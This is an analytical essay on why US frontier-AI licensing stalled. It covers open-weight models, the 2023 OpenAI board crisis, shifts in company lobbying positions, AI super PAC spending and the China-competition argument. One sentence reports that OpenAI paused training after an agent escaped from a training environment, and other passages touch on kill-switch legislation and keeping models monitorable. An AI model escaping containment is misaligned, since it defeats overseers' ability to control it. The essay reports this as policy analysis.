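In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, about six months behind the best closed ones. It also reported that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

This strengthens the safety case for controlling open weights, because a model six months behind the frontier is far more dangerous in 2026 than in 2023. It also makes a license that covers only closed models less useful. If a regulator blocks the release of a closed model with a dangerous ability, an open model with the same ability may appear about six months later. The delay could still be valuable if it gives defenders time to fix the software that the model can attack.

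Opponents of licensing can also point to an American company's six-month lead over the best open model. A 90-day review, the limit in Romney's 2024 bill, would take up half of that lead. More businesses rely on open models now, so restrictions would do them more harm. An American law also cannot recall weights that foreign developers have already published.

The blogger Scott Alexander expects open-weight models to cause a serious incident eventually, but he opposes spending political effort on banning them beforehand because he thinks the government will act quickly after the first one. That is plausible for hacking. Waiting is riskier for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be very large, and Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve too fast for a smaller attack to serve as a warning.

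The coalition for open weights has grown. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed the July letter against early limits on open models, according to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI was one of them, so both of the companies that asked most clearly for licenses in 2023 have now signed. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed the signatures as meaningless because the companies gave up nothing by signing. Anthropic did not sign and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

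The accusation of regulatory capture has also persisted. On September 16, 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, accused large AI companies of using regulation to limit open-source rivals. The same day, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in the liberal New Republic, argued for regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

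### Did the opposition stop licensing?

The opponents' clearest victory was against SB 1047, a California safety bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, credited them with a "winning crusade" against it. In Congress, no licensing bill reached a vote. The opponents gave senators who already distrusted new agencies another reason to hesitate, and they probably helped keep a licensing requirement out of the Senate roadmap. But crowded committees, staff shortages and the low odds of any bill passing could have produced the same result without them.

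There is better evidence that open-source concerns shaped the terms of later proposals. The Romney group's framework allowed for the open release of low-risk models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in summer 2026, would require large companies to be able to shut down their models. Mowshowitz notes that it applies only to models a company hosts, not to downloaded weights. Thresholds are weaker evidence of the opponents' influence, since Altman and *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested them before the Senate forums began.

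Licensing is still on the agenda despite this opposition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Some defenders of open models now seek protection for these models within whatever law Congress passes. In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a legal "safe harbor" for open weights in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance made that request on December 2.

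## Did the OpenAI board crisis discredit AI safety advocates in Washington?

Another explanation for the stall is that advocates of strict rules lost credibility. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, six months after he testified before the Senate. Within five days he was set to return, and many investors and commentators blamed the episode on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to some of the directors. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. If the crisis made their warnings look reckless, licensing could have lost some support in Congress.

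### The firing and the return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Four directors decided to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." It gave no examples and did not accuse him of neglecting safety.

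A majority of the staff protested. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing a new board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. By the night of November 21, OpenAI had agreed to rehire Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

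### What the directors' reasons turned out to be

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, which attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI released only the summary, and the board that commissioned the review had an interest in restoring calm.

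The former directors' accounts mostly agree with the summary about the motive. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). He was angry about a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its rival Anthropic's. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, she described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not settle why the board had acted, because the claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

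Sutskever gave the most detailed account under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked her claims with the other people involved. Murati repeated the substance of her complaint at the OpenAI trial, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

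Safety was part of the dispute. One section of the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, though Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. McCauley testified that the board doubted its ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Directors who thought AI was dangerous had more reason to worry about a chief executive they couldn't trust, but the directors do not describe in this testimony a plan to slow AI down by firing him. Sutskever and Toner are also unlikely to have conspired, since he had at one point supported removing her from the board because he thought her paper was inappropriate.

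### How effective altruism got the blame

Little of this was public in November 2023. The New York Times reported on November 21 that Altman had clashed with Toner over her paper, but the memo, the sworn testimony and Toner's own account came out later. The board had explained its decision in one vague sentence, and other people supplied their own explanations. By November 20, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was speculating about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" that had destroyed $80 billion in value. ("EA" is effective altruism, and "decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and noted that at least two directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. Roberts also pointed out the parallel with Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist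 and founder of the exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud that month.

Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in an opinion article that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors and tutors for everyone. The news site Semafor called effective altruists "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms." Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* questioned that judgment. An OpenAI spokesman said that no director was an effective altruist, but The Daily Beast's *How AI doomerism caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman firing fiasco* dismissed the denial.

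The directors also made the story easier to believe. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. That weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the idea, that Toner was the most supportive director, and that the talks ended very quickly. An investor could see this as an attempt to hand the company to a more safety-minded rival, but it could also have been an inexperienced board looking for a way out of an unexpected crisis.

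Some people rejected the ideological explanation even at the time. Reid Hoffman, another early investor, called the firing "a failure of board governance," Fortune (2023) reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman had lied to directors and that the firing was not about AI safety or effective altruism. But the ideological explanation had circulated for several months before the WilmerHale summary and Toner's account appeared. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, complained that the "EA-coup" story had become a "cached explanation," meaning one that people repeat without checking.

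### Who paid the congressional fellows?

Effective altruism already had a problem in Washington. In October 2023, a month before the firing, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely linked to the movement, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the AI forums with Schumer, each had one of these fellows. Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries.

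Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes how Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A later Politico article quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the network "an epic infiltration."

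The effective altruism network included supporters of licensing. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that RAND's Jason Matheny, who had called for a licensing regime in 2023, had longtime ties to effective altruism and had served until the end of that year on a trust that helps govern Anthropic. A senator could reasonably ask whether advice from these people was independent.

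However, the critics in October made almost the opposite complaint from Armstrong's. They feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies now. Within five weeks, people had accused the AI safety movement both of serving the AI companies and of trying to wreck the biggest one, OpenAI.

This kind of funding was not unusual. In December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting a program that had placed six researchers in Senate offices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The fellows' presence also doesn't reliably predict what senators did. Blumenthal proposed licensing in September 2023, while Heinrich, Rounds and Young helped write a roadmap that left it out.

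### Accelerationists and "doomers"

The crisis also gave publicity to effective accelerationism, an online movement whose name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers want to develop technology as fast as possible and regard caution as the greater danger. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, which was hostile to the movement, called Altman's return a "resounding victory" for accelerationists and attributed it to rich investors who disliked a nonprofit's decision.

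Critics of AI safety advocates had formed their views before the crisis. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI risk researchers were "paid to be doomers." His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," published that October, argued that slowing AI would cost lives. The term "doomer" later spread from investors to government. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company's model had raced far ahead of the others, an argument unrelated to OpenAI's board. The crisis may have made the insult more popular, but its use in 2025 is weak evidence of what senators thought in late 2023.

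### Did the backlash sink licensing?

The timing is partly consistent with the claim. Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation ready by the end of 2023. The crisis came six weeks before that deadline, and he never introduced a licensing bill.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce their licensing framework |
| October 2023 | Politico reports on the fellows; Biden signs his executive order |
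| November 17–21, 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman, and the company agrees to rehire him |
| December 6, 2023 | Senators hold their forum on AI risk |
| April 2024 | The Romney group proposes a license for frontier models |
| May 2024 | The Senate roadmap leaves licensing out |
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill |
| December 2024 | The Romney group introduces a bill with a blocking power |

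But there was no licensing bill for frontier models that the crisis could have stopped. The framework was an outline when the crisis began, and the only bill that would have created a licensing office, from Warren and Graham, covered dominant platforms. In December, Fortune (2023) noted that Schumer was already calling comprehensive AI legislation "exceedingly ambitious."

Lawmakers who commented on the crisis mostly wanted more oversight. Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023) quoted Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, as seeing more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road." Axios expected the turmoil to strengthen the case for regulation and teach lawmakers not to depend so heavily on Altman. The Daily Wire's *Silicon Valley rep calls for OpenAI transparency* reported that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, demanded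 on November 27 that the board reveal its safety concerns and raised the possibility of a House hearing. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited Altman's firing in a letter asking OpenAI about its safety practices and whether "federal intervention may be necessary," according to The Verge (2024).

These reactions make sense, because OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to overrule commercial interests, yet it could not keep one executive out for even a week. Anyone who had relied on companies to govern themselves had a new reason to want an outside regulator. All four of these lawmakers were Democrats, though, and Republicans may have drawn a different lesson in private.

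Safety advocates kept their access to policymakers after the crisis. Two weeks after Altman's return, several of them submitted statements to the Senate forum on AI risk. Five months after the crisis, two Republicans, Romney and Moran, helped propose a true licensing requirement. They would probably not have done so if "AI safety" had become toxic in the Senate.

California's experience supports the same conclusion. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, and opponents emphasized the connection. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. This is only partial evidence about licensing, because the bill would have required safety plans and reasonable care rather than a license, and because Democrats controlled the legislature.

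Public opinion about AI barely changed. Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and 51% a year later. Those surveys did not cover licensing or effective altruism, and few voters are likely to have followed the dispute closely. A backlash among investors and congressional staff would not show up in them.

Testimony from staff would be better evidence, but none of the reporting on the crisis or the fellows described above quotes an aide who says the crisis turned a senator against licensing. The closest testimony is about industry lobbying, which lawmakers and lobbyists credited for the lack of movement on AI bills in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The lawmakers have less reason than the lobbyists to exaggerate lobbying's success. The number of organizations lobbying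 on AI reached 460 in 2023, almost three times the previous year's total.

By May 2025 the mood in the Senate had changed. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at a hearing where Altman and other executives testified. The hearing is weak evidence that safety advocates had lost their standing because of the board crisis, since an election had intervened and the arguments against regulation that he recorded were about China, innovation and Europe, not effective altruism. Two weeks later the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to expand the role of its AI Safety Institute. Members of both parties could still support work on AI risk when its purpose was national security.

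The crisis therefore probably did not cause the licensing effort to fail, though it may have made some senators and donors more reluctant to be associated with it. To find a larger effect, researchers would need drafts and emails from the offices of Blumenthal and Hawley, or interviews with the staff who worked on the framework that winter. A survey of congressional aides before and after November 2023 would be better evidence.

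The crisis had clearer effects inside OpenAI, the best-known company to have asked for licenses, than in Washington. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI broke up her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI. Microsoft gained a nonvoting seat at board meetings. These changes don't prove that the crisis caused OpenAI's later turn against licensing, but the crisis left fewer people at the top who were likely to object.

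## Why did the companies that favored licensing stop asking for it?

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licenses in 2023. Two years later, leaders of both companies told the Senate not to make developers wait for government approval. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for mandatory tests in 2023, supported transparency laws in 2025, and in June 2026 called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

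### OpenAI and California's SB 1047

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose Wiener's frontier safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon argued that federal agencies were better placed to handle national security risks such as biological weapons, that states would compete with the federal government for a small pool of experts, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

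The letter was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, because he had asked for a federal agency and SB 1047 was a state bill that required no license. But OpenAI was no longer pressing for a federal license. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that the company supported: one to establish the federal AI Safety Institute in law, one to widen access to computing for research, and one on AI education. None would have required anyone to get permission for a model. Kwon did not mention the Romney group's plan for a federal license, published four months earlier, which had a threshold for future models much like the one Altman had described.

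OpenAI went further in March 2025. Its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies, with relief from state AI laws for the companies that joined.

### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing on competition in AI. The chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

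Cruz's question was loaded, since hardly anyone would defend a "heavy-handed" process. Altman could have rejected such a process and still defended licensing for a few very advanced models, as he had in 2023. Instead he talked about what American companies needed to stay ahead: training data, chips, data centers, and the freedom to build products people want. He was also nervous about "standards being set too early." In 2023 he had wanted a government agency to set the standards, but now he thought the industry should work them out and a government body could then adopt them.

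Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust the plane without testing it themselves. The example works against him because that trust depends partly on a regulator that certifies airliners.

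Altman's most specific evidence came from Europe, where he said OpenAI often launched products late because of the long process before a model could be released, leaving users there months behind those in other countries. He told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework. When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records.

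Altman's written statement is harder to reconcile with his 2023 position. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he did not ask for licensing or an agency, and wrote mostly about OpenAI's mission, how people were using AI and how fast it was improving. He also said OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during President Trump's time in office. The licensing he proposed in 2023 was for models approaching that level, which by his own forecast were now less than four years away.

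### Limits without a regulator

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a different position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Passing each new threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary with the same title).

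OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The score depends on which text the model predicts, and someone would have to choose that text and run the test. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

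Like a license, the requirement to demonstrate safeguards puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that a laboratory had met it, or what would happen to one that hadn't. Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is fair as a description of its enforcement. Still, OpenAI had accepted that a developer should prove its safeguards before going further, a principle Altman had not defended in the Senate 18 months earlier.

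### Anthropic goes from transparency to blocking

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and the Illinois law in early 2026, and also wanted a federal transparency standard. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these laws were no longer enough. He proposed requiring testing by qualified third parties and letting the government block a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

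Amodei gave two reasons for not asking for this earlier. First, he wrote, it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency would produce the evidence for a better law later. Second, most policymakers and companies saw AI as an ordinary technology, and measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls "have felt like all that was possible."

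The first reason does not fully explain Anthropic's record, because Amodei had already told the Senate in July 2023 that new models should pass rigorous safety tests before release. Anthropic's 2025 position was therefore a retreat from that request, though it was also a step toward a later one. The political reason explains the retreat more easily. According to Amodei, the evidence changed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity.

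### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft changed its position the most, since it had published the most detailed licensing plan of 2023. At the May 2025 hearing, its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and warned that "pre-approval requirements," including those imposed by states, would slow innovation. Smith still wanted some legislation, because he thought a lightweight American AI law would give the country more influence abroad. He pointed out that Congress had never passed a general privacy law and that most large American companies now follow Europe's rules at home.

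Smith also explained that before Microsoft releases a product built on OpenAI's models, a joint board of the two companies decides whether the model is safe to deploy, Microsoft's own board then reviews the application, and the product must pass tests. Microsoft therefore already required approval before release. In 2025 Smith objected to the government making that decision, a role Microsoft had offered it two years before.

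Google and Meta had not asked for licensing. By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft had moved much closer to Google's 2023 position against a central AI regulator. A dash in the table means that the company's statements described above leave the point unclear.

| Year and company | License | Testing | Transparency law | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, OpenAI | Asked for one | Required before release | – | – |
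| 2023, Microsoft | Asked for licenses for models and data centers | Required before release | – | – |
| 2023, Anthropic | Did not ask for one | Required before release | – | – |
| 2023, Google | Opposed a central regulator | – | – | – |
| 2024, OpenAI | Backed federal bills without one | Supported the federal AI Safety Institute | – | Wanted federal rules for frontier models, not state ones |
| 2025, OpenAI | Called prior approval "disastrous" | Voluntary | – | Supported it |
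| 2025, Microsoft | Warned against prior approval | Done by companies | – | Warned against state approval rules |
| 2025, Anthropic | – | – | Supported state and federal laws | – |
| 2026, OpenAI | Did not ask for one | Proof of safeguards at each threshold, with no enforcer named | – | – |
| 2026, Anthropic | Asked for a blocking power | Required, by outside testers | Supported, but called insufficient | Opposed without adequate federal safeguards |

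### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Some of the same people and companies also put money into elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and advocates light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's policy, but legislators could hardly ignore that OpenAI's president was helping to pay for campaigns against stricter rules.

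The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). A spokesman said the money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Employees of OpenAI and Google have also donated to the group. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counts another $30 million from undisclosed sources.

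Meta set up its own committees, some for state races in Texas and Illinois. The same tracker shows two more Meta committees, with $65 million between them, that had stayed dormant, and only $1.9 million in spending. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Innovation Council Action, another group that favors deregulation, had pledged about $100 million.

The Leading the Future network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. In her newsletter, Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White counts $80.8 million for the network's main super PACs. According to her tracker, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future finished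 the campaign with just over $20 million left.

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

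In October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. In November, Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, more than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

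These results are weak evidence of what voters think of licensing. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed part of the Democratic victory to anger over data centers, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but that count combines two industries. Crypto groups supplied $170 million of the industries' $250 million, as White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, and they spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race.

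The super PACs also cannot explain why OpenAI and Microsoft turned against prior approval, because Leading the Future was formed three months after the May 2025 hearing.

### Did they change their minds?

Altman says he changed his position because he learned more and became more worried about excessive regulation. Europe's delays gave him a real reason to dislike slow approvals. However, he had already warned in 2023 that an agency could slow American companies and let China overtake them, and he asked for one anyway. He did not tell the Senate in 2025 why those risks now outweighed the benefits, and by his earlier standard, his forecast for artificial general intelligence should have made licensing more urgent.

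A sincere change of view fits the later statements better. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman had wanted tests for that danger in 2023, so an actual escape would plausibly lead him to ask for proof of safeguards again. Amodei likewise pointed to what a new model could do when he asked that officials be able to block models. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A large company could afford testing more easily than a small one, but the rule would also let officials stop Anthropic's best product.

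### Did competition force the change?

A license would bind every American laboratory, so competition among them is a poor reason to oppose one. Licensing could even help a cautious company by slowing less cautious rivals. Altman and Brockman made this argument for shared limits in November 2026, saying OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost." Competition therefore explains the essay fairly well.

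Foreign competition explains more of the 2025 testimony. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, estimated at the hearing that Chinese language models were two to six months behind American ones. If he was right, waiting a few months for approval could have erased that lead. Altman and Smith both described AI as a race for customers around the world, and an American license would not slow their foreign rivals. But Anthropic faced the same rivals and asked for stricter rules a year later, so competition did not determine a company's position.

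### Did they follow whoever was in power?

In August 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, OpenAI called his executive order on AI "landmark" in its letter. Cruz opened the May 2025 hearing by attacking that order, and Altman departed from his script to say how inspired he was by Cruz's remarks on American innovation. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes," which had changed since 2023.

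OpenAI also needed more from Washington by then. In January 2025 Altman had joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and at the hearing he asked for faster permits, more energy and favorable rules on training data. A company making such requests has a strong reason not to contradict a committee chair. This best explains why Altman and Smith both accepted Cruz's framing readily.

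This explanation fits SB 1047 less well, because OpenAI opposed the bill while Democrats held both the White House and the California legislature. Democrats were divided, though, and Kwon's letter cited objections from Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two California Democrats in Congress. The November 2026 essay came out less than four weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, which looks like another adjustment. But Altman had already told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

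Amodei admitted to adapting somewhat when he wrote that transparency laws had seemed like all that was possible. His June 2026 proposal only partly fits this explanation. He saw policymakers becoming more open to action and praised Trump's executive order as a step in the right direction, but he asked for much more than the Republicans in charge were offering.

### Was the support ever firm?

OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have placed little burden on the company at first, and Altman indicated in his written statement that he would accept registration instead. In 2024, once real bills appeared, OpenAI supported lighter measures, as one would expect if it had never been strongly committed to licensing. Its later proposals have had a similar weakness. Critics described OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 as a cover for "regulatory nihilism." Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on technology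 policy in 2023 and 2024, gave the company credit for the paper but told Fortune (2026) that most of it was not new.

Weak support explains OpenAI's silence about licensing in 2024 better than it explains why the company called the idea "disastrous," since a half-hearted supporter could have dropped it without attacking it. Weak support also does not fit Microsoft very well, because a company that only wanted to appear responsible had no need to design a second license for its own data centers. OpenAI's commitment was most likely weak and gave way when the politics changed. Microsoft's commitment looks firmer in 2023, so the change in politics and the race for foreign customers probably did more to change its position.

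The reversal came too late to have caused the first failures in Congress. Altman testified in May 2025, a year after the Senate roadmap left licensing out and five months after the Romney group replaced its license with a blocking power. OpenAI's silence in 2024 may have done more harm, since the Romney group's plan could have benefited from the support of the company that had made licensing famous. By the 2025 hearing there was little left to oppose, and Schatz told the witnesses he didn't think anyone, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval.

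## How did competition with China become an argument against licensing?

When Altman first asked for an AI agency in May 2023, he mentioned China as one of the things that could go wrong with it. Two years later, beating China was the theme of a Senate hearing at which he and Microsoft's president rejected prior approval. The argument behind that change has four premises:

1. A license would delay American developers.
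2. China would not delay its own developers by as much.
3. The American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers a license would reduce.

Opponents of licensing need all four. The first three establish only that a license has a cost, which most of its supporters accept.

### From the 2023 hearings to DeepSeek

Within days of Altman's testimony, Americans for Prosperity warned that licensing would "allow China to further close the gap" in AI. The group did not estimate the size of the gap or the delay licensing would cause. Blumenthal and Hawley saw no conflict between regulating American companies and holding back China, and their September framework combined licenses at home with export controls on advanced models and hardware.

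On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million, not counting research, staff and the purchase of chips. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

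DeepSeek's release made it much easier to believe that the American lead was narrow. But several of Washington's early responses were restrictions on China, not relief for American developers. Before the end of January, Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI trade and research ties with China. House members proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, though it eased that restriction in the summer.

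R1 also came too late to explain why Congress dropped licensing, since the Senate roadmap and the Romney group's bill had both left it out in 2024.

The Senate Commerce Committee called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race." Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness for five words on what the government should do to "make sure we win." Their answers were about electricians, AI education, construction, supply chains and "policies to help us run faster." None named safety rules as the obstacle, although Altman and Smith attacked prior approval later in the hearing. In his account of the hearing, Mowshowitz compared the mood to the "missile gap," the mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States. He thought the participants made China look much more competitive than it was.

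### Would a license slow American developers?

Licensing would delay some releases, but the delay could be shorter than the review. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A regulator could do much of its review in that time.

A license that covers only release would also let a developer train its next model during the review. If a company finished a new model every four months and each one went through a 90-day review, it would still release a model every four months, each about three months later than without the review. The American lead over China in released models would shrink by at most three months in total, however many models were reviewed.

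This calculation favors licensing because it assumes that the law sets a deadline and the agency meets it, and because it leaves out the sales and user feedback a company loses while it waits. A license for training would set companies back more, because it could hold up the research itself.

Delay can also have benefits. Fist and Khan point to a US government program of 30 days' early access, which lets defenders use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. They doubt that this would work as well against engineered viruses, since nobody can patch a human body like software.

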